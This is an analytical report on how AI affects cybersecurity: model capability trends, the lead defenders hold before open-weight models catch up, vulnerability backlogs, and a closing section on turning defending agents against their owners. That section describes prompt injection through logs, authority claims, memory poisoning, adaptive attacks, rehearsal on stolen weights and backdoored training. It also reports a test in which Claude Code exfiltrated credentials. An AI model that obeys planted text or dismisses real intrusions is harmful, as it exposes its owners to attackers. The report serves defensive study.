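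METR's estimate of how fast models' time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might matter more.

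For a security team, the larger problem is that a time horizon gives the length of tasks that the model fails half the time. That error rate is too high for an agent that locks accounts or closes alerts. For unsupervised work, the team needs to know the length of tasks that the model completes 99 times out of 100, which is shorter.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, as OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks show. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. OpenAI cautions that better models may not account for all of the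 improvement, because researchers may have changed what they gave the agents.

Within these averages, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Neither is a security task as such. Still, a company that had tested its agents only on monitoring would have badly overestimated how well they could write that code, and a company that tests them only on triage could likewise overestimate how well they make repairs.

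This unevenness is a bigger problem in security than in research. A researcher can give agents the tasks they are good at and do the rest, and every success is a gain. Responding to an attack requires several tasks to all succeed. Suppose a model has to notice an intrusion, work out what the intruder reached, cut off the intruder's access and repair the flaw. If it succeeds at each of the first three 95% of the time and at the repair 25% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all four about 21% of the time. Making the first three steps perfect would raise this only to 25%.

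Attackers also look for whatever the defenders do worst. Anthropic's roadmap likewise describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Overlapping safeguards reduce this problem, because two-person approval may stop a thief whom the triage agent missed. But a security chief can learn little about the weakest task from an average success rate, even one that is rising quickly.

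### Reasons for doubt

Much security work depends on knowing the company. In an article that Egypt Independent carried, Evan Peña, chief offensive security officer at the security firm Armadin, argues that advanced models are good at researching vulnerabilities and writing exploits but lack a human hacker's sense of what matters most in an organisation. Peña was talking about attackers, but a defender can let its model search the company's chat and documents, as CLUE does. This should solve a good part of the problem, though it requires giving the agents more access. It won't help with what nobody wrote down. If the employee who signed in from Lisbon mentioned the holiday only over lunch, the agent can find out only by asking.

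Feedback is a harder problem, because much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score. This works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but says that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

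Security work includes both kinds of task. A model that tries to get past a classifier gets immediate feedback on whether it succeeded, which may help explain why Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early. But when a model closes an alert that was real, it may never get feedback on the mistake. Serious intrusions are rare, victims may not notice them for months, and the next one may look nothing like the last. Companies can stage attacks to create more feedback, but a model trained on these may mainly become good at detecting staged attacks. "Eyes on everything" is probably a harder goal than automated red-teaming, because Anthropic can have AI read all its development records by January and still not know how much the AI overlooks.

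Accountability also limits automation, regardless of how good the models are. Clinton writes that only people with the authority to accept a risk can deliberately accept it. In its April guidance, Anthropic likewise left it to people to decide how to contain an attack, whether to disclose it and what to tell customers. Even if a model could give better advice on these decisions than anyone at the company, the company would still need someone to answer for the outcome. If the work is measured by the number of decisions, models may not do most of it until companies change their rules.

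Models could do most of this work, measured in tasks and hours, before they are as good as the people they replace. In *Cybersecurity Changes I Expect in 2026*, the security practitioner Daniel Miessler doubted that agents would match a good, experienced security person in 2026, and possibly in 2027, but he expected teams to use them anyway because hiring people is slow and difficult. He thought this would happen largely by accident, as a team with a vacancy gives some of the work to an agent, the agent does it tolerably well, and the team eventually stops trying to hire someone for the job.

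## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

The skills that make a model useful for routine security work also make it useful for breaking into systems. AI probably favours defenders in the long run, provided they fix the flaws their models find. At present it helps well-staffed companies that control their own code far more than it helps the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software. These volunteers receive reports of flaws found by models much faster than they can fix the flaws, and attackers may soon have models that find the same ones.

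### What defenders have that attackers lack

A company can give a model its source code, settings, logs and a list of everything it runs, while an outsider usually has to guess at these from how the system responds. In its April guidance, Anthropic therefore told companies to scan their own code with "the same kind of model an attacker would use" before attackers do. This advantage is much smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

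Defenders also get the strongest models first. Brockman writes that in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws.

A single repair can also protect many people. When the maintainers of a widely used program fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safe from that flaw, and attackers who relied on it have to find another.

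Brockman expects AI to change the economics of security in the defenders' favour. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code than people do, and hopes to use them for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Even the best attacking model would find nothing to exploit in code without flaws. But a proof covers only what the specification requires. For example, the internal web page that let a payroll clerk read secret results did check that visitors were employees. A proof of that check would have succeeded, because nobody had specified that visitors also had to belong to the project.

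Brockman also tried a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour, partly by moving the site to another host. Many of the issues were probably harmless on their own. The example shows how little time a thorough check now takes, but it is an unusually easy case because the site had one owner, who could approve every change immediately, and an outage would have affected few people.

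### The defender's window

The defender's window is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of a similarly capable open-weight model. During these months, defenders can search for flaws with a tool that most attackers don't have. Afterwards, anyone can download a comparable model, remove its safeguards and run it where no developer can monitor it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a frontier model released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second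 comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Attacks also get cheaper once open-weight models catch up with closed ones. A long attack run on one of these networks cost about $85 with the older Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, it cost $1.19.

If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, open-weight models of similar skill would have appeared between August and November. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, the dates would be March to June 2027. These projections are rough, and AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in skill that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

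Some attackers don't wait for open-weight models. They buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, which may leave defenders almost no window to make repairs first. Many defenders also start late because they have no early access. A company that always has the newest model gets a new window with every release, but it must finish its repairs before the next open-weight model catches up.

### Why attackers may still gain more

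In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed research and real incidents for each stage of attack and defence. They concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, but could later help defenders more if defenders coordinated. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software were research demonstrations, while AI-driven fraud and phishing were already widespread. Defenders used AI to detect threats but rarely to sort and repair vulnerabilities.

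Both parts of that description are out of date. OpenAI's Defense Factory now automates much of the work between finding a flaw and fixing it, and models have broken into real companies. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Brockman, OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials that had leaked onto the internet. But some reasons to expect attackers to gain more do not depend on the state of the technology in 2025.

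An attacker can try a thousand exploits and lose little if 999 of them fail, even if some crash the victim's server. A defender has more to lose from a mistake, because a bad patch can take down a service that customers rely on. Even at the Defense Factory's low rollback rate, about seven of 1,400 fixes would have to be rolled back. So a defender tests each patch, deploys it in stages and keeps a way to undo it, all of which takes time that the attacker doesn't need.

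Defenders also need permission to make changes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that all offensive problems are technical. Many defensive problems are organisational as well. Someone has to agree to an outage, pay to replace an old system, or tell a department it can no longer use its favourite software. A better model does little to speed up these decisions.

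Attackers have an advantage at the first step of a break-in, because they need only one way in while the defender must close them all. But they usually have to take several more steps before reaching anything valuable, and any of these can reveal the intrusion. If an attack takes ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the defender catches it about 65% of the time. This is why good monitoring can protect a company that still has unknown flaws, and why missed alerts are so damaging.

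### What happens when both sides invest more

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws, so its effect is like both sides investing more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how such an increase changes an attacker's chance of success. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army cannot guard a long border, so the first extra troops on each side mostly help the invader find a gap. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

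As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
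| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides find more of the flaws, the attacker's position improves until each side finds half of them, and then gets worse. But even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker is more likely than not to have one that works.

The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic for defenders. Two people running the same model on the same code tend to find many of the same flaws, so a defender who scans first removes much of what the attacker would have found. This is the best argument for using the window. But the assumption that defenders repair everything they find is far too optimistic, and when repairs fall behind, more searching mostly adds to the list of unrepaired flaws. If both sides find 90% of the flaws but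 the defender repairs only half of those it finds, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws, twice as many as at the worst point in the table.

The model also leaves out new code. If new code adds flaws to a program as fast as its owners remove them, the program never reaches the bottom of the table. This is why Brockman's hope for more secure code matters so much.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

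The best recent evidence of how well AI models can attack comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. AISI followed standard defensive practice in this test and, unlike in earlier ones, did not deliberately leave a route for the models to discover.

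Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for the two models and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, although they are statistically compatible with a true rate of a little under 80%. Progress has been fast. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's earlier, much weaker network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

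Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold would have, but no passwords. The network had automatic security controls but no people monitoring it and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a test that a model always passes cannot show how much more the model could do.

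The lack of defenders in Zero Energy matters most here, because a test of how well a model attacks unopposed cannot show which side AI helps more. A median of 15.4 hours would give a watchful security team plenty of time, since a triage agent such as CLUE investigates an alert in three or four minutes. But that helps only if the intrusion raises an alert and the agent doesn't dismiss it, and the test measures neither. The time available is also shrinking, because the newer model needed little more than a third as long as its predecessor.

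The low cost helps both defenders and attackers. At $168 a run, a company could attack a copy of its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year. For about the same money, a criminal could try 50 different companies and would profit if one attempt succeeded. The company gets the full benefit only if it fixes the weaknesses each run finds.

Results on real software are more modest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite.

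Real attackers have so far used AI mainly to do familiar things faster. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software written for red-teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't have done before. The timing fits the projected closing of the Mythos Preview window, but the methods don't suggest that the attackers needed a model that strong. Many companies' most urgent repairs may therefore be old ones they have been putting off.

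### How many flaws get repaired?

Project Glasswing provides the best public record of how fixing software flaws compares with finding them. Besides supporting its partners, Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. By May 2026, the company had concluded that progress was "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" the flaws.

On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws it had disclosed to 281 open-source projects and 97 patches it knew of. Coopersmith (2026) posted these numbers to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual findings. It found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according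 to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

That would mean maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws, a lower share than in May. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher figure for almost the same total. Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws in 680 projects, or about 12%. The figures may differ because the ledger lags behind the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 additional fixes since September, which seems implausibly few for hundreds of projects. Even by the higher figure, about seven in eight reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

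These counts also exclude much of the project's benefit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own numbers and found that only part of it held up. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without those fixes being counted. Outsiders cannot check that work, though, and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this after the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust its data without the details.

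Possible flaws also have to wait for review before maintainers hear about them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them, or 17%, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of those they examined. If the rate were similar for the rest, which is far from certain, about 30,000 real flaws would still be awaiting review.

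Anthropic's response is a free scanning service that open-source projects can choose to join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company lacks the people to validate everything its models find. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts this work to the maintainers. It notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The rejected reports may still have described real bugs that the maintainers doubted anyone could exploit. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such reports, but the burden on maintainers is real, since someone at curl had to read all 34.

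Large organisations repair much more. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number may include many small problems, such as an account with slightly too much access, so it isn't comparable with the count for open-source flaws. Counts of fixes also don't measure how many problems remain.

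### Why most open flaws do no harm, so far

By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, a share that has held steady, according to VulnCheck figures that the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

The number of flaws doubled while the share exploited held steady, which means about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from no more than about 700 the year before. Yet in early November, UK officials had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of discoveries. Both can be true because a flaw counts as exploited whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand.

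Flaws that Anthropic's models found seem, if anything, less dangerous than average. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. The average rate of 1.4% would predict about six. Many of these entries are new, though, so attacks on them may still come to light.

If defenders knew in advance which flaws attackers would use, the backlog would hardly matter. At the historical exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would use about 60 of the flaws in the roughly 4,500 open Glasswing reports. Defenders can make reasonable guesses about which ones, and Anthropic recommends a public scoring system that estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw within 30 days. But the historical rate reflects what was worth a human attacker's time. When a model can turn a flaw into an exploit for a few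 dollars, flaws that nobody used to bother with may become worth attacking, and the rate could rise.

### Is the window long enough?

Whether defenders can finish in time depends on the size of the backlog, the rate of new findings and the rate of repair. If *B* flaws are open at the start, people confirm *n* new ones a month and fix *r* a month, then

open flaws after *t* months = *B* + (*n* − *r*) × *t*.

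To clear the list within *W* months, they need *r* to be at least *n* + *B*/*W*. The table applies this to an imaginary company and an imaginary volunteer project, using the two ends of AISI's estimate as values of *W*.

| | Company | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
| Open flaws at the start | 1,200 | 120 |
| New findings per month | 100 | 20 |
| Fixes per month | 400 | 15 |
| Open after 4 months | 0 | 140 |
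| Open after 7 months | 0 | 155 |
| Fixes per month needed to finish in 4 months | 400 | 50 |
| Fixes per month needed to finish in 7 months | 271 | 37 |

The company finishes just in time even if the window is short. The volunteers start with a tenth of the backlog but never finish, because they fix fewer flaws than they receive. A longer window wouldn't help them unless they also worked faster.

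Deployment uses up part of the window. If a finished patch takes a month to reach every machine, the company has only three months of a four-month window for repairs, and 400 flaws would still be open on at least some machines when attackers catch up. If the patches are public, attackers can also use them to find the flaws before every machine is updated.

The real Glasswing numbers resemble those of the volunteers. Between late May and November, the number of known patches rose from 97 to 629, an increase of roughly 90 a month, while Anthropic disclosed about 600 new flaws a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. To clear them in seven months while new reports kept coming, they would have to work more than ten times as fast.

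This comparison makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. A report doesn't create the flaw it describes, so a growing list partly means that people know more about code that was always unsafe. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. And the work is spread over 680 projects, which average fewer than seven open reports each. Perfetto, a Google project, dealt with 17 real flaws in about ten weeks. For many projects, the difficulty may be finding anyone with time to start.

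### A company's own code and volunteers' code

A company can decide to put security first, as OpenAI did in its emergency effort. OpenAI could also test each patch on a copy of its service and then install it on its own servers. Volunteers who maintain a program usually work on it in their spare time, cannot test every way people use it, and cannot make anyone install an update.

Maintainers also receive reports from anyone who has a model. In its April guidance, Anthropic acknowledged that many maintainers had begun to ignore anything that looked AI-generated, because so much of it was worthless. It asked people to send a report only after a human had verified it, and to include a working demonstration and a proposed patch. This moves some of the work back to the reporting side, which has more money and computing power. Anthropic also plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, starting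 in January 2027. If that means publishing the details after 30 days, it will push busy companies to act, but a volunteer who is on holiday for half of that time may not have a fix ready.

How well a project can patch flaws depends more on staff and money than on whether its code is public. Linux is open source, but its developers, many of whom work for large technology companies, patched over a thousand flaws in a month. A small library that one person maintains may run on just as many machines without that support.

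An AI developer cannot avoid this problem by securing only the code it writes, because most companies' software is mostly made of open-source components. The developer can quickly protect its own systems by patching its copy of a component without waiting for the volunteers who maintain it. But it then has to reapply the patch to every new version until the maintainers accept it, and everyone else who uses the component remains exposed in the meantime. Paying for a maintainer's time would probably help both the developer and those other users more than sending another hundred reports.

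## Can attackers turn a defending model against its owner?

Attackers can also target the defending model by planting text in its inputs. A triage agent reads logs, emails, code and suspicious files, and attackers write part of that material. When someone fails to sign in, for instance, the log keeps whatever username they typed. To reach most other agents, an attacker has to get text onto a web page or into a document that the agent will later open, but security software collects attackers' text automatically because its purpose is to record attacks.

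Language models receive their owner's instructions and the material they examine as one stream of text. Training teaches them to treat the two differently, but they don't always do so. Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable to prompt injection, and that nobody knew how to prevent it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

An attacker who manipulates a defending agent can get it to dismiss evidence of a break-in, which the agent can do without special access, or to use its access on the attacker's behalf. The second danger tends to grow as the agent becomes more useful. CLUE, for example, investigates well because it can search so much of Anthropic's internal information, and an intruder would want that same ability.

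### Planted text in logs and files

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this directly on security work. They generated artificial logs of common attacks and planted text in a field that an outsider could fill in. Then they had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The hypothetical attacker had no password and did not know the model's instructions.

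Crude orders to ignore previous instructions never got the model to label an attack as harmless. Two subtler kinds of text did much better. One was written as if it came from the company's security staff, and the other imitated the log's formatting and then added a finished verdict. The table shows how often each succeeded, first with no defence and then with the defence that worked best on average. Under that defence, the model was instructed to treat log fields as untrusted data and could give only a few fixed answers.

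| Task | False claim of authority: no defence | With defence | Imitated formatting: no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise it | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

The fixed answers did not help everywhere. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of the labelling cases when the model had only the warning about untrusted data, and more than twice as often when it also had the fixed answers.

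The summaries are the most worrying result. With imitated formatting and no defence, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act in 96% of cases, though it never explicitly called an attack harmless. A company that checked only for wrong labels would have noticed almost none of these failures.

These rates don't carry over to current models. Pandey and Bhujang tested one model, without tools, on artificial logs. But there is other evidence that a plausible story works better than an order. In 2025, Check Point Research, a security firm's research group, found real malware containing a crude instruction to AI analysers, which the model recognised and refused to follow. *ALIBI* (2026) describes a more careful attack, in which the malware's cover story presents it as a legitimate security component and gives innocent reasons for its suspicious functions.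 The story contains no commands, so a filter that looks for them would miss it. The model does what its owner asked and writes a well-organised analysis, but reaches the wrong conclusion.

This weakness hasn't clearly lessened in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 does.

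A manipulated agent with tools can take harmful actions as well as write a bad summary. *Cybersecurity AI*, a study from August 2025, found that servers could hijack the AI agents testing them for weaknesses, and that the attacker could end up controlling the tester's own systems. A year later, at the hacker conference DEF CON, researchers from the startup Tenet demonstrated an attack through logs and alerts, as SecurityWeek reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, even a firewall that works correctly can pass on the attack, because it records the hostile requests it blocks, and an agent that later reads the record may follow the instructions in it. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents.

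### Employees, memory and other agents

Attackers can also get an employee to pass on their instructions. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an ordinary-looking request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup tasks with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

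The 24-out-of-25 success rate measures how reliably one well-written prompt works once an employee has pasted it. It doesn't measure how many employees would fall for the request, or how many such prompts would work. The rate was high because Anthropic's protections within the model depend on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. The company believes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

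Turning a defending model against its owner may be getting easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. A defending model has to help with work that looks like hacking, so it cannot refuse everything suspicious.

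A security team can expose its own agents to an attack by discussing it in writing. After the exercise, staff discussed the prompt in the company's internal chat until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. They then added a marker to the thread so that the team would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Planted text does more damage if it gets into an agent's memory. Many agents keep notes, instruction files or working folders between sessions and reload them every time they start. If an attacker tricks a triage agent into noting that sign-ins from a certain address are approved maintenance, the agent may close every later alert about that address. OpenAI's Defense Factory passes a shared file of notes from one round to the next, and a false entry in such a file could mislead many agents.

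One agent may also trust another too much. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading the hostile material and passing on only the relevant facts, so the main agent never sees the planted text. But if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw log, a deceived sub-agent makes the attacker's claim more credible. Pandey and Bhujang's results on summaries suggest that this matters for systems like CLUE, where an orchestrator combines the findings of several sub-agents. If one of them leaves out the attack, the orchestrator may have no reason to check the original log entry. Clinton writes that agents at Anthropic now routinely message each other in the company's chat, and that the company logs these messages.

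Tampering with a model's training takes more access than the attacks above, but the result lasts longer. An attacker could train a model to ignore malicious programs that carry a particular mark. The model would still do well in ordinary tests, because none of the test programs would carry the mark. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low.

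If a company trains its triage model on analysts' past decisions, an attacker may not need access to the training system to corrupt the model. Anyone who can repeatedly trigger one kind of harmless alert can influence what analysts treat as normal, and later what the model classifies as normal.

### From one attempt to a thousand

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs a benchmark for prompt injection. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5 to 6%.

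If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000. An outsider can easily send a thousand requests to a public website, and the site may log them all.

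The measured 5 to 6% is lower than the 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts that each succeed 0.1% of the time. Rounding could explain this, since a true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 attempts. But targets also differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose attempts never succeed in 92% of the situations in a test, and succeed 1.25% of the time in the other 8%. The average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts now succeed in 5.7% of situations, and 1,000 attempts in only 8%.

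The September results for newer Claude models, on a later Gray Swan benchmark with different attacks, fit this explanation.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Rounding is too small to explain the gap for the first two models. Most models from other companies did far worse, with attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%.

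Assuming independence can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure will improve, and what seems safe against one set of attacks may not be safe against the next. The 63% is therefore a rough guide to how quickly small risks add up, and the true figure for a particular company could be much lower or higher.

Failed attempts also leave evidence. A username that contains instructions to an AI is a strong sign of an attack. If a security team has a 5% chance of noticing each failed attempt and shuts the attacker out once it does, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before being noticed, however many attempts they planned. This protection requires something other than the deceived agent to check for planted text, and it disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere.

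### Rehearsing on a stolen copy

An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can practise without setting off any alarms. They can try thousands of texts, keep one that works almost every time, and send it to the real target once. They can also search for attacks that the model misses even when no text has been planted, for example by changing a malicious program until the copy classifies it as harmless.

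No one appears to have measured this with stolen weights, but another Gray Swan test shows how much practice helps. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's probes added, which inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

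| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe until Gray Swan trained a better attacker, which found at least one successful attack in each of the 40 scenarios, even with probes in place.

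Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Attackers who stole the model's weights could practice on their own copy, which would remove much of that risk. They would still know only part of the setup, since they would lack the company's instructions, tools, filters and internal documents. If they had stolen those too, they could rehearse under almost real conditions.

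Attackers can also practise without stealing anything. Gray Swan's attackers trained on older models and then succeeded against newer ones, so a public model related to the defending model may be good enough to practise on. A developer can at least watch for suspicious use of its public models and close the accounts involved. A company that defends itself with an open-weight model has no such protection, because anyone can download a copy.

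The Fable 5.1 figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which responds when Anthropic's cyber classifier stops a request to Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That is encouraging but not conclusive, because Fable 5.1 answered only the requests the classifier let through, and these may have been easier to resist. Security work often looks like hacking, so the same classifier might often redirect a defending model's work to a model that is easier to deceive. Vetted organisations can avoid at least some of this redirection by applying for Mythos, the version with looser cyber safeguards.

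### People, better models and narrower access

Human analysts fall for tricks too, and the February exercise worked only because an employee was tricked, so it is unfair to compare models with a perfect analyst. But Pandey and Bhujang didn't test people on their logs, so their results don't show whether a model is easier to deceive than a tired analyst.

Models have one clear disadvantage, which is that copies of the same model share blind spots. This also limits Anthropic's code-review agents. If two analysts each independently fall for a trick one time in ten, both will fall for it one time in a hundred. But when a prompt works on a model 24 times out of 25, asking a second copy will rarely help. An attacker who finds such a prompt can also use it against every company that runs the same model in a similar way. A second reviewer protects better if it is a person or a different model, and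 if it looks at the original evidence.

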